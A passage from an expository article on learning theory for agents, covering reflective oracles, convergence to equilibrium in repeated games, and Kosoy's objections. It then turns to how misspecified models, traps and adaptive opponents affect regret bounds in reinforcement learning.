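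This proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure, which shows that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate its answers ever more closely, but with no known bound on how long this takes. The procedure numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^(−k). At stage 3, for example, there are nine possible values for each of three queries, or 729 combinations. The procedure checks a combination by running the queried programs for k steps and looking for contradictions with the assigned answers. If it finds none, it refines the probabilities and adds another query. If every refinement fails, it goes back and tries another combination.

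Since a reflective oracle exists, some path through the search continues forever. Each stage has finitely many combinations, so the procedure eventually stops revising its choice at that stage, although there is no general way to tell when it has stopped.

Reflective oracles are therefore weaker than halting oracles. Suppose some program could use any reflective oracle to decide whether other programs halt. Then a program with the limit-computable oracle could work out roughly how the oracle would answer a question about that program, without asking it, and do the opposite. This calculation would involve no randomness, so the program's output would be definite. The oracle would then have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

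### A class that contains its own best responses

In a game with two actions, 0 and 1, each program with access to the oracle defines a strategy, which plays 1 with probability q after a given history. These oracle-computable strategies include every computable strategy. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never finish, so every program defines a proper strategy. This makes it easy to list all the oracle-computable strategies, which is impossible for the computable strategies alone.

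The Bayesian mixture over this class also belongs to it. A program can calculate the mixture's forecast by estimating each strategy's probabilities through repeated queries and averaging them by their prior weights. Because the program never runs the strategies, it can itself be one of them. Solomonoff's weights sum to less than 1 and can only be approximated from below, so Wyeth and colleagues handle them by constructing a program that refers to its own forecasts. The resulting strategy ζ satisfies the dominance inequality ζ ≥ w(π) · π for every strategy π in the class, which is sufficient for merging.

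The class must also contain a best response to these beliefs. A program can estimate the expected payoff V of each action to any accuracy, since discounting limits how much distant rounds matter. The difficulty is ties, because no finite calculation can show that two estimated values are exactly equal. The solution is to build a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)

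and to ask the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the player shows heads. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

Players who hold the belief ζ about one another therefore have a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any computable repeated game whose payoffs each player knows, their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability, using the oracle's random answers to randomize.

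This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class lacks the diversity that the theorem requires. For some randomizing strategies in the class, no deterministic strategy in the class picks only moves that the randomizing strategy might make. If all the programs are numbered T₁, T₂, …, one such randomizing strategy queries the oracle in round t about which move Tₜ is more likely to make, and makes the other. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, and in round t, Tₜ makes a move that the randomizing strategy never makes in that round.

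Foster and Young's result is harder to set aside. Its random payoffs are uncomputable with probability 1, so the new theorem doesn't cover them, but it does cover the player who gets 1.03 for winning with tails and will randomize only at one exact forecast. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the mixture includes programs that never finish, and that the oracle can fill in their probabilities so that the two actions have exactly equal value. So the players' convergence to equilibrium depends both on what they learn from each other's moves and on how the oracle adjusts their beliefs.

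The main correction in the 2025 paper is the result for known repeated games. Leike and colleagues had said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied, but had not constructed the strategy class or proved that it met the theorem's conditions. They had also said that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. The 2025 paper also extends the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs, where the values of q for the outputs must sum to 1.

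### When the players do not know the game

Players whose priors contain a grain of truth can still play badly forever if they also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, scored as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the opponent always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Each player's prior gives some weight to the true game, but much more to the possibility that any departure from their own pattern will lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever departs. Yet the matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and the opponent could do so by showing the opposite of the matcher's pattern.

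Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players explore more. A player draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Here a hypothesis is any environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, so players need not know the rules or how many opponents they have, if any. Each period must be long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and the share covered must approach 100% over time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for instance, 29 steps cover 95% and 44 steps cover 99%.

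Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that, in every environment in such a class, the expected gap between a Thompson sampler's future reward and the best achievable future reward shrinks to zero. When several Thompson samplers play each other, each player's environment consists of the game and the other players. If they all use the same oracle, and their priors can be computed to any accuracy using it, this environment is in the class. Leike and colleagues conclude that in any computable game, for every ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too.

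The theorem compares strategies only from the current position onwards. If an early experiment has trapped a player in a state where reward is zero forever, every strategy is optimal from then on, so the player still satisfies the theorem's conclusion. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players may also stay wrong about moves nobody makes.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles are also useful for a single agent. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future behavior instead of searching through long plans. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. For the self-model to be accurate, the agent's own policy must be among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues had no class of policies with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues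 show that the class of oracle-computable policies has it.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as an agent that plans if an additional condition is met, and they conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable classes. Roughly, an action the agent would not normally take must not leave its self-model with much worse plans than usual. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproves the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, the paper constructs a Solomonoff prior and an environment in which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though the agent has a grain of truth.

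They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the agent's actions and percepts together, and its forecasts come from a mixture ρ of these programs. An oracle answers queries about ρ only, reporting whether ρ(b | h), the probability that the next bit is b given the history h, is greater than p. The programs in the mixture may use this oracle, so ρ partly forecasts processes that query ρ. As with reflective oracles, a fixed point exists, and the oracle's answer may be random when ρ(b | h) equals p.

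The two devices differ in how they treat programs that never finish. If such a program has 10% of the weight, a reflective oracle can let it add anything from 0 to 10 percentage points to the forecast probability of a 1. In the new device, it adds nothing to the forecast of either bit, which is closer to Solomonoff's original method. However, the new device requires all agents to use the same prior, and a program must fix a limit on its oracle queries before each output bit. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents look a finite but growing number of steps ahead, with errors that shrink towards zero.

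Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach a state in which each plays nearly a best response to its own beliefs. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. For example, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma with Leike's payoffs might assign probability c to the other player making the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth ¾c and defecting ¼c + (1 − c), so cooperating is better if c is above 2/3, whereas both players defect in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

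### Kosoy's objections

In 2016, Kosoy proposed using hypotheses that describe the world only in part. In the same proposal, she acknowledged that reflective oracles show the grain-of-truth problem can be solved in principle, but raised three objections to them as a final answer.

The objection Kosoy considered least serious is that reflective oracles are uncomputable, whereas real agents have strict limits on time and memory. Kosoy thought that versions within such limits could probably be built, and admitted that it was equally unclear how to make the rival proposal feasible. Limit-computability answers only part of this objection, since someone who stops the search for an oracle early cannot know how accurate the resulting answers are.

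Games between equals are one case of a general task, reasoning about a world more complex than oneself. Another objection, which Kosoy thought might be the hardest to meet, is that it is unclear which other realistic cases a reflective oracle helps with. If it helps with few, then either the oracle is a poor model of how agents handle complexity, or agents need one design for games and another for everything else. Kosoy found the second possibility unlikely, because it would allow an AI that surpasses humans at physics and engineering but fails badly in games. Reflective oracles also help with self-prediction, but that is still reasoning about an agent. It does not help a learner with limited computing power forecast a physical process that it cannot simulate.

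The remaining objection is that there are many reflective oracles, and the theorems require all players to use the same one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each runs a program that asks the oracle what the other will do and responds optimally. One reflective oracle has both keep left, and another has both keep right. The drivers pass safely if they share an oracle, but they may crash if they use different ones, because each receives a confident and wrong prediction. In Kosoy's view, a shared oracle selects an equilibrium for every game in advance, whereas a realistic theory should explain how the players come to agree on one.

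Of the three objections, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) repeats only this one, and Kosoy describes the agents' design there as "essentially centrally coordinated". Wyeth and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that it is "hard to see" how to justify a shared oracle. They suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, and it is natural for an agent that predicts itself.

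Kosoy suggested in 2016 that the problem might disappear for some natural family of oracles, if any agent that can run with one oracle in the family can at least approximately run with any other. The family cannot include all reflective oracles. A program that never finishes does not constrain how the oracle fills in its probabilities, so for any probability distribution, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Limit-computable oracles cannot do this for every distribution. Every computable strategy is available with every reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other strategies are. The reflective universal inductor also requires coordination, because its users must share a prior as well as an oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior determines a unique one.

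## Why a wrong model costs an agent more than a forecaster

Reflective oracles put the truth in a learner's hypothesis class only under idealized conditions, so most real learners will have only false hypotheses. This does limited harm to a forecaster, because under log loss a Bayesian mixture does nearly as well as its best hypothesis on every sequence. An agent with the same hypotheses can lose far more, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, its mistakes change the data it learns from, and some of those mistakes can't be undone.

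### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose the bird believes that the seed rates of its two levers always add up to 100%. In fact A gives seeds 70% of the time and B 90%. The bird starts with A and will switch only if A's failures come to outnumber its successes. There is a 57% chance that this never happens. In that case the bird learns A's rate correctly, infers that B's rate is 30%, and presses A forever, getting on average 0.2 fewer seeds per press than B would give.

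Greater patience would not help. A bird that doesn't know B's rate has a reason to try B if it cares enough about the future, but this bird thinks pressing A reveals as much about B as pressing B would, so it expects to gain nothing by trying B. The same false belief would not hurt a forecaster who only had to predict the seeds from A.

Berk showed that a Bayesian's posterior settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth. To extend this idea to agents, Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, weight the error about each action by how often the agent takes it:

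K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · D(P_a ‖ Q_θ,a).

σ(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, P_a is the true distribution of the results, Q_θ,a is the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An action the agent never takes drops out of the sum. For the bird that always presses A, the hypothesis "A 70%, B 30%" has K = 0, a perfect fit, although it is wrong about B by 60 percentage points.

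### Mistakes that change the data

Trying every action is not always enough either, because the agent's beliefs determine how it acts, and how it acts determines which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk-Nash equilibrium as a state in which the two are consistent:

1. The agent's strategy is optimal given its belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimize K for that strategy.

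In a game, every player must meet both conditions. A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs in place of the second. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents with a wrong model converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow extreme ones, and assumes that

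second performance = first performance + effect of the feedback + noise.

Suppose the instructor begins by praising every above-average performance and criticizing the rest. Criticized students average −0.80 the first time and 0 the second, so criticism seems to add 0.80, and praise likewise seems to subtract 0.80. The instructor is then tempted to criticize good performances too, and holds back only because an undeserved verdict on a performance s damages the instructor's reputation by κ|s|. If κ is 1.81, the only equilibrium is to criticize the 84% of students who score less than one standard deviation above average. Criticism then seems to add 0.29 and praise to subtract 1.53, so the apparent advantage of criticism has grown from 1.6 to about 1.8.

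The instructor keeps using both praise and criticism forever and never discovers the error. An observer who applied the same formula to an honest instructor's feedback would also overrate criticism, but that error would stay at 1.6 because the observer's beliefs would not affect who receives praise. A slightly larger class of models would solve the problem. If the instructor allowed for the possibility that only a fraction of the first performance carries over to the second, the instructor would learn from the data that this fraction is zero and that feedback has no effect.

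### Traps

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 1% incurs a log loss of 4.6 if it happens, and can then carry on as before. An agent may instead take an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone, called a trap. Suppose that in one environment, one first move leads forever to heaven (a loss of 0 at every step) and the other to hell (a loss of 1), and that a second environment swaps the two moves. A policy that makes the right move for the first environment with probability p has an expected regret per step of 1 − p there and p in the second. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least ½ in one of the environments, however patient the agent is.

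Realizability does not help with traps, so *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* treats them as a separate problem, to which neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good answer. It considers only classes that agents can learn.

But a wrong model makes traps more dangerous, because an agent may not suspect that they exist. Suppose that under all of the bird's hypotheses, the levers work the same way on every press, and any lever might be the best. To have low regret whichever hypothesis is true, a patient bird has to try every lever repeatedly. If one of the levers actually breaks the seed dispenser for good, none of these hypotheses is true, and this exploration will sooner or later lead the bird to press that lever.

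### A policy that passes every test in its class

An agent that does well in a broad class of environments can still do badly in others. Matolcsi shows this with an example that involves no traps and no mistaken beliefs about untried actions. Each turn, the agent chooses between action X, which incurs no loss, and action Y, which incurs a loss of 1. It also observes a 0 or a 1, but this doesn't affect its loss, so it should always play X.

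The agent's class consists of bandits, environments in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the latest action. One possible policy is to play Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 010101… and to play X forever after the first deviation.

In a bandit environment, the pattern soon breaks. Let q be the probability of observing a 0 after playing Y. The policy always plays Y on the first turn, plays it on the second with probability q, on the third with probability q(1 − q), and so on, so its expected total cost is

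1 + q + q(1 − q) + q²(1 − q) + …

For q = ½ this is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The largest possible value is about 2.15, when q is 0.73. Regret is scaled so that a loss of 1 on every turn gives a total of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the policy's regret is at most 0.0022 in every bandit environment, and it tends to zero as γ approaches 1. By the usual standard, the policy learns the class. But in a world where the observations alternate, it plays Y on every turn, and its regret is 1.

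A little noise in the pattern doesn't help. Matolcsi describes a variant that keeps playing Y as long as the pattern has had at most √n irregularities in n observations, which is 100 in the first 10,000. Its regret in bandit environments is still negligible.

Enlarging the class is not enough. The class could include every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. One of these environments produces alternating bits, so a policy with low regret in all of them can't have this flaw. But it can have the same flaw for another sequence, such as one with a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square greater than 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). Every hypothesis in the class makes a long stretch of this sequence extremely improbable, so the policy can do anything when it occurs and still have low regret. A random string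 would be just as improbable, but the agent would be very unlikely to meet the one string that triggers the flaw, whereas a simple mathematical pattern could easily occur in a real environment.

Low regret inside the class therefore implies nothing about performance outside it. This is true of forecasters too. A forecaster could give the wrong bit a probability of 99% for as long as the bits alternate and still have a small expected excess loss for every coin in its class. But Bayesian forecasting also has a guarantee for each individual sequence, which rules this out. In this example, the exponential weights algorithm would also avoid the agent's flaw, because the agent knows the loss from both actions on every turn. It would not be enough in general, because an agent that affects its observations cannot tell what it would have seen if it had acted differently.

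### Bayes-optimal agents and false promises

A Bayes-optimal policy must minimize expected loss under its prior, which is a stricter requirement than low regret. Matolcsi shows that this can be enough to ensure that an agent never plays an action Y when another action X is better whatever the next observation is. The result holds if every hypothesis says that the agent's actions don't affect its observations, and at least one gives every finite sequence of observations positive probability. Replacing Y with X at any point would then lower the loss on that turn and change nothing afterwards.

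The argument fails if the class includes environments that respond to actions, even if the true environment does not. In Matolcsi's example, playing Y again loses the agent 1 unit more than playing X, but one of the two observations is now much better for the agent than the other. The agent experiments and finds no connection between its actions and what it sees. Then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code: its actions have made no difference so far, but if it plays Y until a certain turn, it will get a long run of good observations. The agent plays Y until that turn, but the reward doesn't come. A new message follows, with an apology and a promise of a larger reward if the agent plays Y until a later turn.

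Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose the hypothesis that the k-th promise is the first true one has weight proportional to 2^(−k), and all other hypotheses make such messages very improbable. Then the next promise is true with probability of about one half, however many have failed. Suppose also that each reward, valued at the deadline, is worth 4 units for each turn the agent has to play Y. Then a unit the agent gives up now brings an expected 2 units at a deadline n turns away. Those 2 units are worth 2γⁿ today, which is more than 1 as long as n is below about 0.69/(1 − γ).

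For γ = 0.999999, that is 693,000 turns. If the first promise requires 1000 turns of Y and each later promise requires twice as many as the last, the agent complies with at least the first ten. Those ten take 1,023,000 turns, which carry 64% of the total weight in its discounted loss. A more patient agent complies for proportionally longer, so the regret does not shrink as γ approaches 1.

None of the hypotheses involves a trap. Under each one, certain actions have consequences for a fixed number of turns, which a patient enough agent can tolerate. The class is therefore learnable, and Bayes-optimal agents do learn it. But the class doesn't include the world in which none of these consequences occur, so the learnability guarantee doesn't apply there. Matolcsi finds that a similarly contrived prior could mislead infra-Bayesian agents too.

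### What a forecaster can learn without the whole truth

Forecasters often do much better than agents when part of the world lies outside their hypothesis class. Suppose that in a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11…, every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The whole sequence is then uncomputable, so the usual theorems about Solomonoff induction don't cover it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether the method would still learn to predict the even bits.

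Lattimore and colleagues show that the probability of the correct even bit converges to 1 if the forecaster rescales the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 to sum to 1 (turning 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, for instance). Without rescaling, it may fail to converge to 1. With rescaling, the probability of the correct bit also converges to 1 wherever a computable rule makes a prediction, if the rule either predicts the next bit or abstains after each history and its predictions are always right.

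Their proof considers programs that predict the sequence correctly up to some point and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, one can stop each of these programs at its first violation, which turns it into a program that prints a finite string and halts. For every infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly its first n bits and halt have a share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with those bits, and this share goes to zero as n grows. The share of the programs that break the rule therefore goes to zero too.

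Lattimore and colleagues took the claim about halting programs from an unpublished proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of that proof, and proved convergence by a different method that also shows how fast the predictions converge. They measure error as the probability given to the wrong bit. The sum of the squared errors at the positions covered by the rule stays bounded, but the plain sum can grow without limit, though slowly. For some rules it reaches ln N / (ln ln N)², up to a constant factor, within N bits. On a fully computable sequence the plain sum stays bounded, so the forecaster loses some accuracy by not having the whole truth in its class, but not much.

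Many practical prediction tasks have the same structure. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting video files into black-and-white and colour. A short program can sort them, but no simple model describes which films people will make. The forecaster can learn the rule for the labels without a correct model of the films.

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the rule is random. For example, they did not settle whether the forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.7 when each even bit is 1 with probability 0.7, independently of everything before it, and some uncomputable process chooses the odd bits. A forum post, *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, raises the question for a similar case, in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an adversary who sees all earlier bits chooses the even ones. Matolcsi guessed that the forecasts converge but that a proof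 would be hard.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a forecaster with a reflective oracle converges to the probabilities given by a rule that may apply at only some positions. The proof compares the forecaster's mixture ξ with a hypothesis that uses the rule's probabilities where the rule applies and copies ξ's forecasts elsewhere. With the oracle, a program can compute ξ's forecasts, so this hypothesis is in the class and has positive weight. By dominance, ξ's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most a constant. The two forecasts are identical where the rule doesn't apply, so all of the excess comes from the positions where it does, and ξ has to approach the rule's probabilities there.

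The question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction. Kusum's argument doesn't apply there because no program in the ordinary class can compute the mixture's forecasts.

The same method works for rules that give only a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8". Let d_t be the distance between the forecast at step t and the permitted range. Kusum shows that for every process that obeys the rule,

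expected sum of all d_t² ≤ ½ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the range and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the forecasts can be expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times in total. So a Bayesian forecaster with a reflective oracle can learn partial claims about the world, much like the ones that Kosoy designed infra-Bayesian hypotheses to express.

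However, good forecasts don't guarantee good actions. The agent that believed the Morse-code promises gave each one a probability of one half, so each failure added about 0.69 units of log loss. After ten broken promises, its excess log loss was only about 7 units, but it had lost more than a million by acting on the same beliefs.

### Whether the failures are contrived

The example of an agent that plays Y whenever its observations alternate tests a general claim, that every policy with low regret in a class behaves sensibly outside it. One exception is enough to refute that claim, even a contrived one. Readers may object that nobody would build such an agent, or give it a prior in which Morse-code messages tend to be true. Matolcsi concedes that the first example seems contrived and asks why an agent would have that particular flaw. Theorists want a claim this general because Bayes-optimal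 policies are usually infeasible to compute, so a real algorithm is more likely to come with a proof of low regret than a proof of optimality.

The objection is stronger against the Morse-code example. A prior that favours short programs should not give much more weight to "comply and you will get the reward" than to "do the opposite and you will get the reward", since the second program is hardly longer than the first. Matolcsi therefore thinks a Solomonoff-style agent is less likely to be deceived, and takes the theorem about selected bits as a sign of this. He remains unsure because a large enough future reward can outweigh a small probability, a problem forecasters don't face. The question also makes sense only if the prior excludes programs with traps, and he doesn't know a natural way to exclude them.

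The objection doesn't apply to Esponda and Pouzo's examples, because they involve mistakes that people commonly make. Besides the instructor, they describe a taxpayer who confuses the average tax rate with the marginal rate, the rate on the last unit earned. Under a progressive tax the marginal rate is higher, so this taxpayer works too much. For example, if income equals effort plus luck, the tax on income z is z²/4, and effort x costs x²/2, the best effort is 0.67, but the taxpayer chooses 0.80.

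The loss in that case is modest, and a different false model would have caused none. Another taxpayer in the same example assumes the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. This is also wrong, because the marginal rate rises with income. But the constant rate that best fits their data equals the average marginal rate around the income they earn, so they choose the optimal effort.

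## Reinforcement learning bounds when the model class is wrong

Some false models cost an agent almost everything, while others cost it nothing. Theorists would like a bound that ties the cost to how wrong the model is. Let ε be the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis in the agent's class. Ideally, after T steps,

total regret ≤ f(T) + C · ε · T,

where f(T) grows more slowly than T and C is a modest constant.

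In this bound, f(T) is the regret from learning, and C · ε · T is the regret that persists because every hypothesis is false. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, f(T) = 10√T, ε = 0.01 and C = 1. The bound on average regret per step is then 0.11 over 10,000 steps and 0.02 over a million, and it approaches 0.01 as T grows. With C = 10 it approaches 0.1. With C = 100 it approaches 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 per step. In forecasting, the exponential weights algorithm achieves C = 1 if ε is the error rate of the best expert.

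### Nearly linear models

Most results concern linear models. Each action has d known numbers, called features, and the model predicts the action's reward as a weighted sum of them, using weights the agent has to learn. The largest prediction error on any action with the best weights is ε.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that a small ε may not help at all. In their example, the agent goes left or right at every step, and exactly one end point gives a reward of 1. With 20 steps there are about a million end points, and the agent has to try half of them on average. The features of each end point are a random direction in a high-dimensional space, where random directions are almost perpendicular. If the weights equal the features of the rewarding end point, the model predicts 1 there and nearly 0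 everywhere else. By a formula in Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, about 11,000 dimensions are enough to keep every error below 0.1.

If rewards were exactly linear in these features, the agent could determine all the weights with about 11,000 well-chosen tries. But when errors of up to 0.1 are allowed, each end point has a set of weights that would be nearly correct if the reward were there, so the agent learns almost nothing about the other end points by finding one empty. It needs about half a million tries, even if it knows everything about the tree except where the reward is.

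This problem would be just as hard if the model class contained the truth, because an agent with one exact hypothesis per end point would need just as many tries. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes a similar point with an n-bit password, which takes about 2ⁿ attempts to guess even if the class contains the truth. Du and colleagues show that a hard problem can remain hard even when it is close to a simple model.

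Lattimore and colleagues found how much accuracy an agent has to give up to learn quickly. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, about 630 tries are enough to find an action within 0.30 of the best, however many actions there are. The agent tries actions whose feature vectors point in varied enough directions, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the action with the highest prediction. Each prediction combines the errors from all the tried actions, which add up to about ε√d in the worst case.

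Requiring more accuracy can greatly increase the number of tries needed. For some sets of features, finding an action within 10ε of the best takes at least 134,000 tries with 10,000 features and at least 36 billion tries with 20,000 features. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) concludes that the same features can be good enough for one accuracy requirement but not another.

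When rewards are noisy and the agent has to choose among k actions in each of T rounds, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a regret of at most about

√(d T ln(kT)) + ε T √d ln T.

This is the desired form, except that C is about √d (times a logarithm) instead of a constant. A forecaster that fits the same linear model avoids this factor because its test cases come from the same distribution as its data, and it only needs to be accurate on average. An agent, by contrast, looks for the highest prediction, which may be high because of an error.

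The factor √d is a worst case. If every action's features are an average of the features of a few actions that the agent can try, the agent's predictions can be accurate to within about 3ε.

The error grows further when the agent has to plan ahead. Lattimore and colleagues consider an agent with a simulator that it can start in any state. If linear functions approximate the long-run value of every policy to within ε, the agent can find a policy that falls short of the best by about ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.001, d = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall, ignoring constants, is 1 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9, but 100 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore useless for a patient agent unless ε shrinks as γ approaches 1.

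### Learning without a simulator

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, came closest to the desired bound for an agent that can learn only by acting. The agent goes through K episodes of H steps each. The value Q(s, a) of an action a in state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode, if it acts as well as possible afterwards. One can calculate the values at one step from those at the next:

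Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward + expected value of the best next action.

Applying this formula to a linear value function for the next step, using the true environment, may give a function that is not linear. The inherent Bellman error, I, is the largest error that the best linear approximation to the result can have, over all linear starting functions.

With d features at every step, the regret over all episodes is, up to logarithms, at most

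H d √K + H √d · I · K.

For H = 10, d = 10 and I = 0.001, the first term is 0.1 per episode after a million episodes and 0.01 after a hundred million. The other term stays at about 0.03 per episode. Zanette and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. The agent's predictions can still be far off for features unlike any it has seen, but if such a prediction makes an action look attractive, the agent tries that action and learns from the result.

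The agent must know I in advance, and nobody had an efficient way to carry out the algorithm's planning step. A small I is also a more demanding condition than a good approximation to the best policy's values, because the formula must turn every linear function into a nearly linear one. If it doesn't, errors can multiply from step to step, and an error that doubles each time grows a thousandfold in ten steps.

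In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that most of this work approximates values rather than the environment, and that it usually requires the approximation to be good in every state. A model of driving that is accurate on dry roads but badly wrong on ice has a large ε, even if the car never drives on ice.

### Competing with the best policy in a class

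An agent could also do without a model and try to match the best policy in some class Π, as an agnostic classifier tries to match the best of N candidates. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li et al., 2023) studies how many episodes this takes if the environment can be anything with a fixed number of steps per episode.

For some classes of 1000 policies, learning takes on the order of 1000/ε² episodes, or 10 million for ε = 0.01, compared with about 69,000 examples for 1000 classifiers. It takes more episodes because each one is informative only about policies that would have taken the same actions, whereas a labelled example shows how every classifier would have done.

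Other classes are much easier. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 in all others. With a million states, there are a million such policies. But in a deterministic environment, a policy can leave the path of always taking action 0 at most once. If an episode lasts 20 steps, the whole class can therefore reach at most 21 different state-action pairs at any one step. Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs its policies can reach at any one step in any deterministic environment. If the agent has a simulator, the spanning capacity determines how much data it needs, up to a factor of about H · ln|Π|.

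Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough to make learning feasible. Jia and colleagues construct an environment that gives the agent a random combination lock in every episode. In some of the locks, the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward from 50% to 75%. With 20 steps there are about a trillion locks, so the agent almost never sees the same one twice, whereas a simulator would let it return to a lock it had already tried. They also show that learning is feasible under an additional condition, which is roughly that there is a small core of policies such that every other policy behaves like one of them until it reaches one of a few special states. Whether some condition is both necessary and sufficient remained open.

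### Unknown opponents

In all these results the environment is unknown but fixed. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, let an opponent influence the environment. The agent plays K episodes of H steps and sees the state and its own rewards, but never the opponent's moves. Its regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight can be as large as the smaller of √(2^H · K) and K, up to a constant. For H = 20, regret may grow in proportion to K for roughly the first million episodes. In the proof, one secret sequence of actions earns the reward, and the opponent scrambles the states so that only the final reward gives the agent any information.

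Tian and colleagues therefore use an easier benchmark, the minimax value, which is the most the agent could guarantee against any opponent. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark grows as K^(2/3). In matching pennies the minimax value is 0, so an agent that breaks even meets the benchmark, even if the opponent always shows heads and the agent could have won every round.

Two later results reduce the growth rate to √K. For a million episodes, that is about 1000 instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. Appel and Kosoy (2025) achieve this rate against an opponent who may react to the agent's actual move. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that allowing such an opponent weakens the benchmark. In matching pennies, an opponent who sees the agent's coin first can win every round, so the agent meets the benchmark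 even if it loses every round.

Liu and colleagues use a stronger benchmark than the minimax value, based only on the strategies the opponent actually used. Against someone who always shows heads, the agent therefore has to win nearly every round. They achieve regret of order √K against any opponent, but their algorithm keeps a weight for every possible table of future losses. For 20 states, 10 steps and 1000 episodes, their upper bound on the number of tables is about 10⁸⁰. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can do as well. The agent must also know the list of possible states, so the theorem covers ignorance about the opponent better than ignorance about the world.

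### Policy regret

As with the traffic forecaster, a comparison in hindsight can mislead if the environment reacts to the learner. Suppose pressing lever A makes both levers fail at the next step, while pressing B does no harm. A bird that presses A 10,000 times gets a loss of 1 at every step but the first. Yet its regret is zero by the usual definition, which compares its loss at each step with the loss it would have had by pressing B at that step, given its actual past. B would have failed too, because the bird had just pressed A.

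Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to correct this. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss at step t after the actions x₁ to x_t. If the agent's actions are X₁, X₂, …, then compared with always taking action y,

ordinary regret = expected sum of f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y),

policy regret = expected sum of f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(y, …, y).

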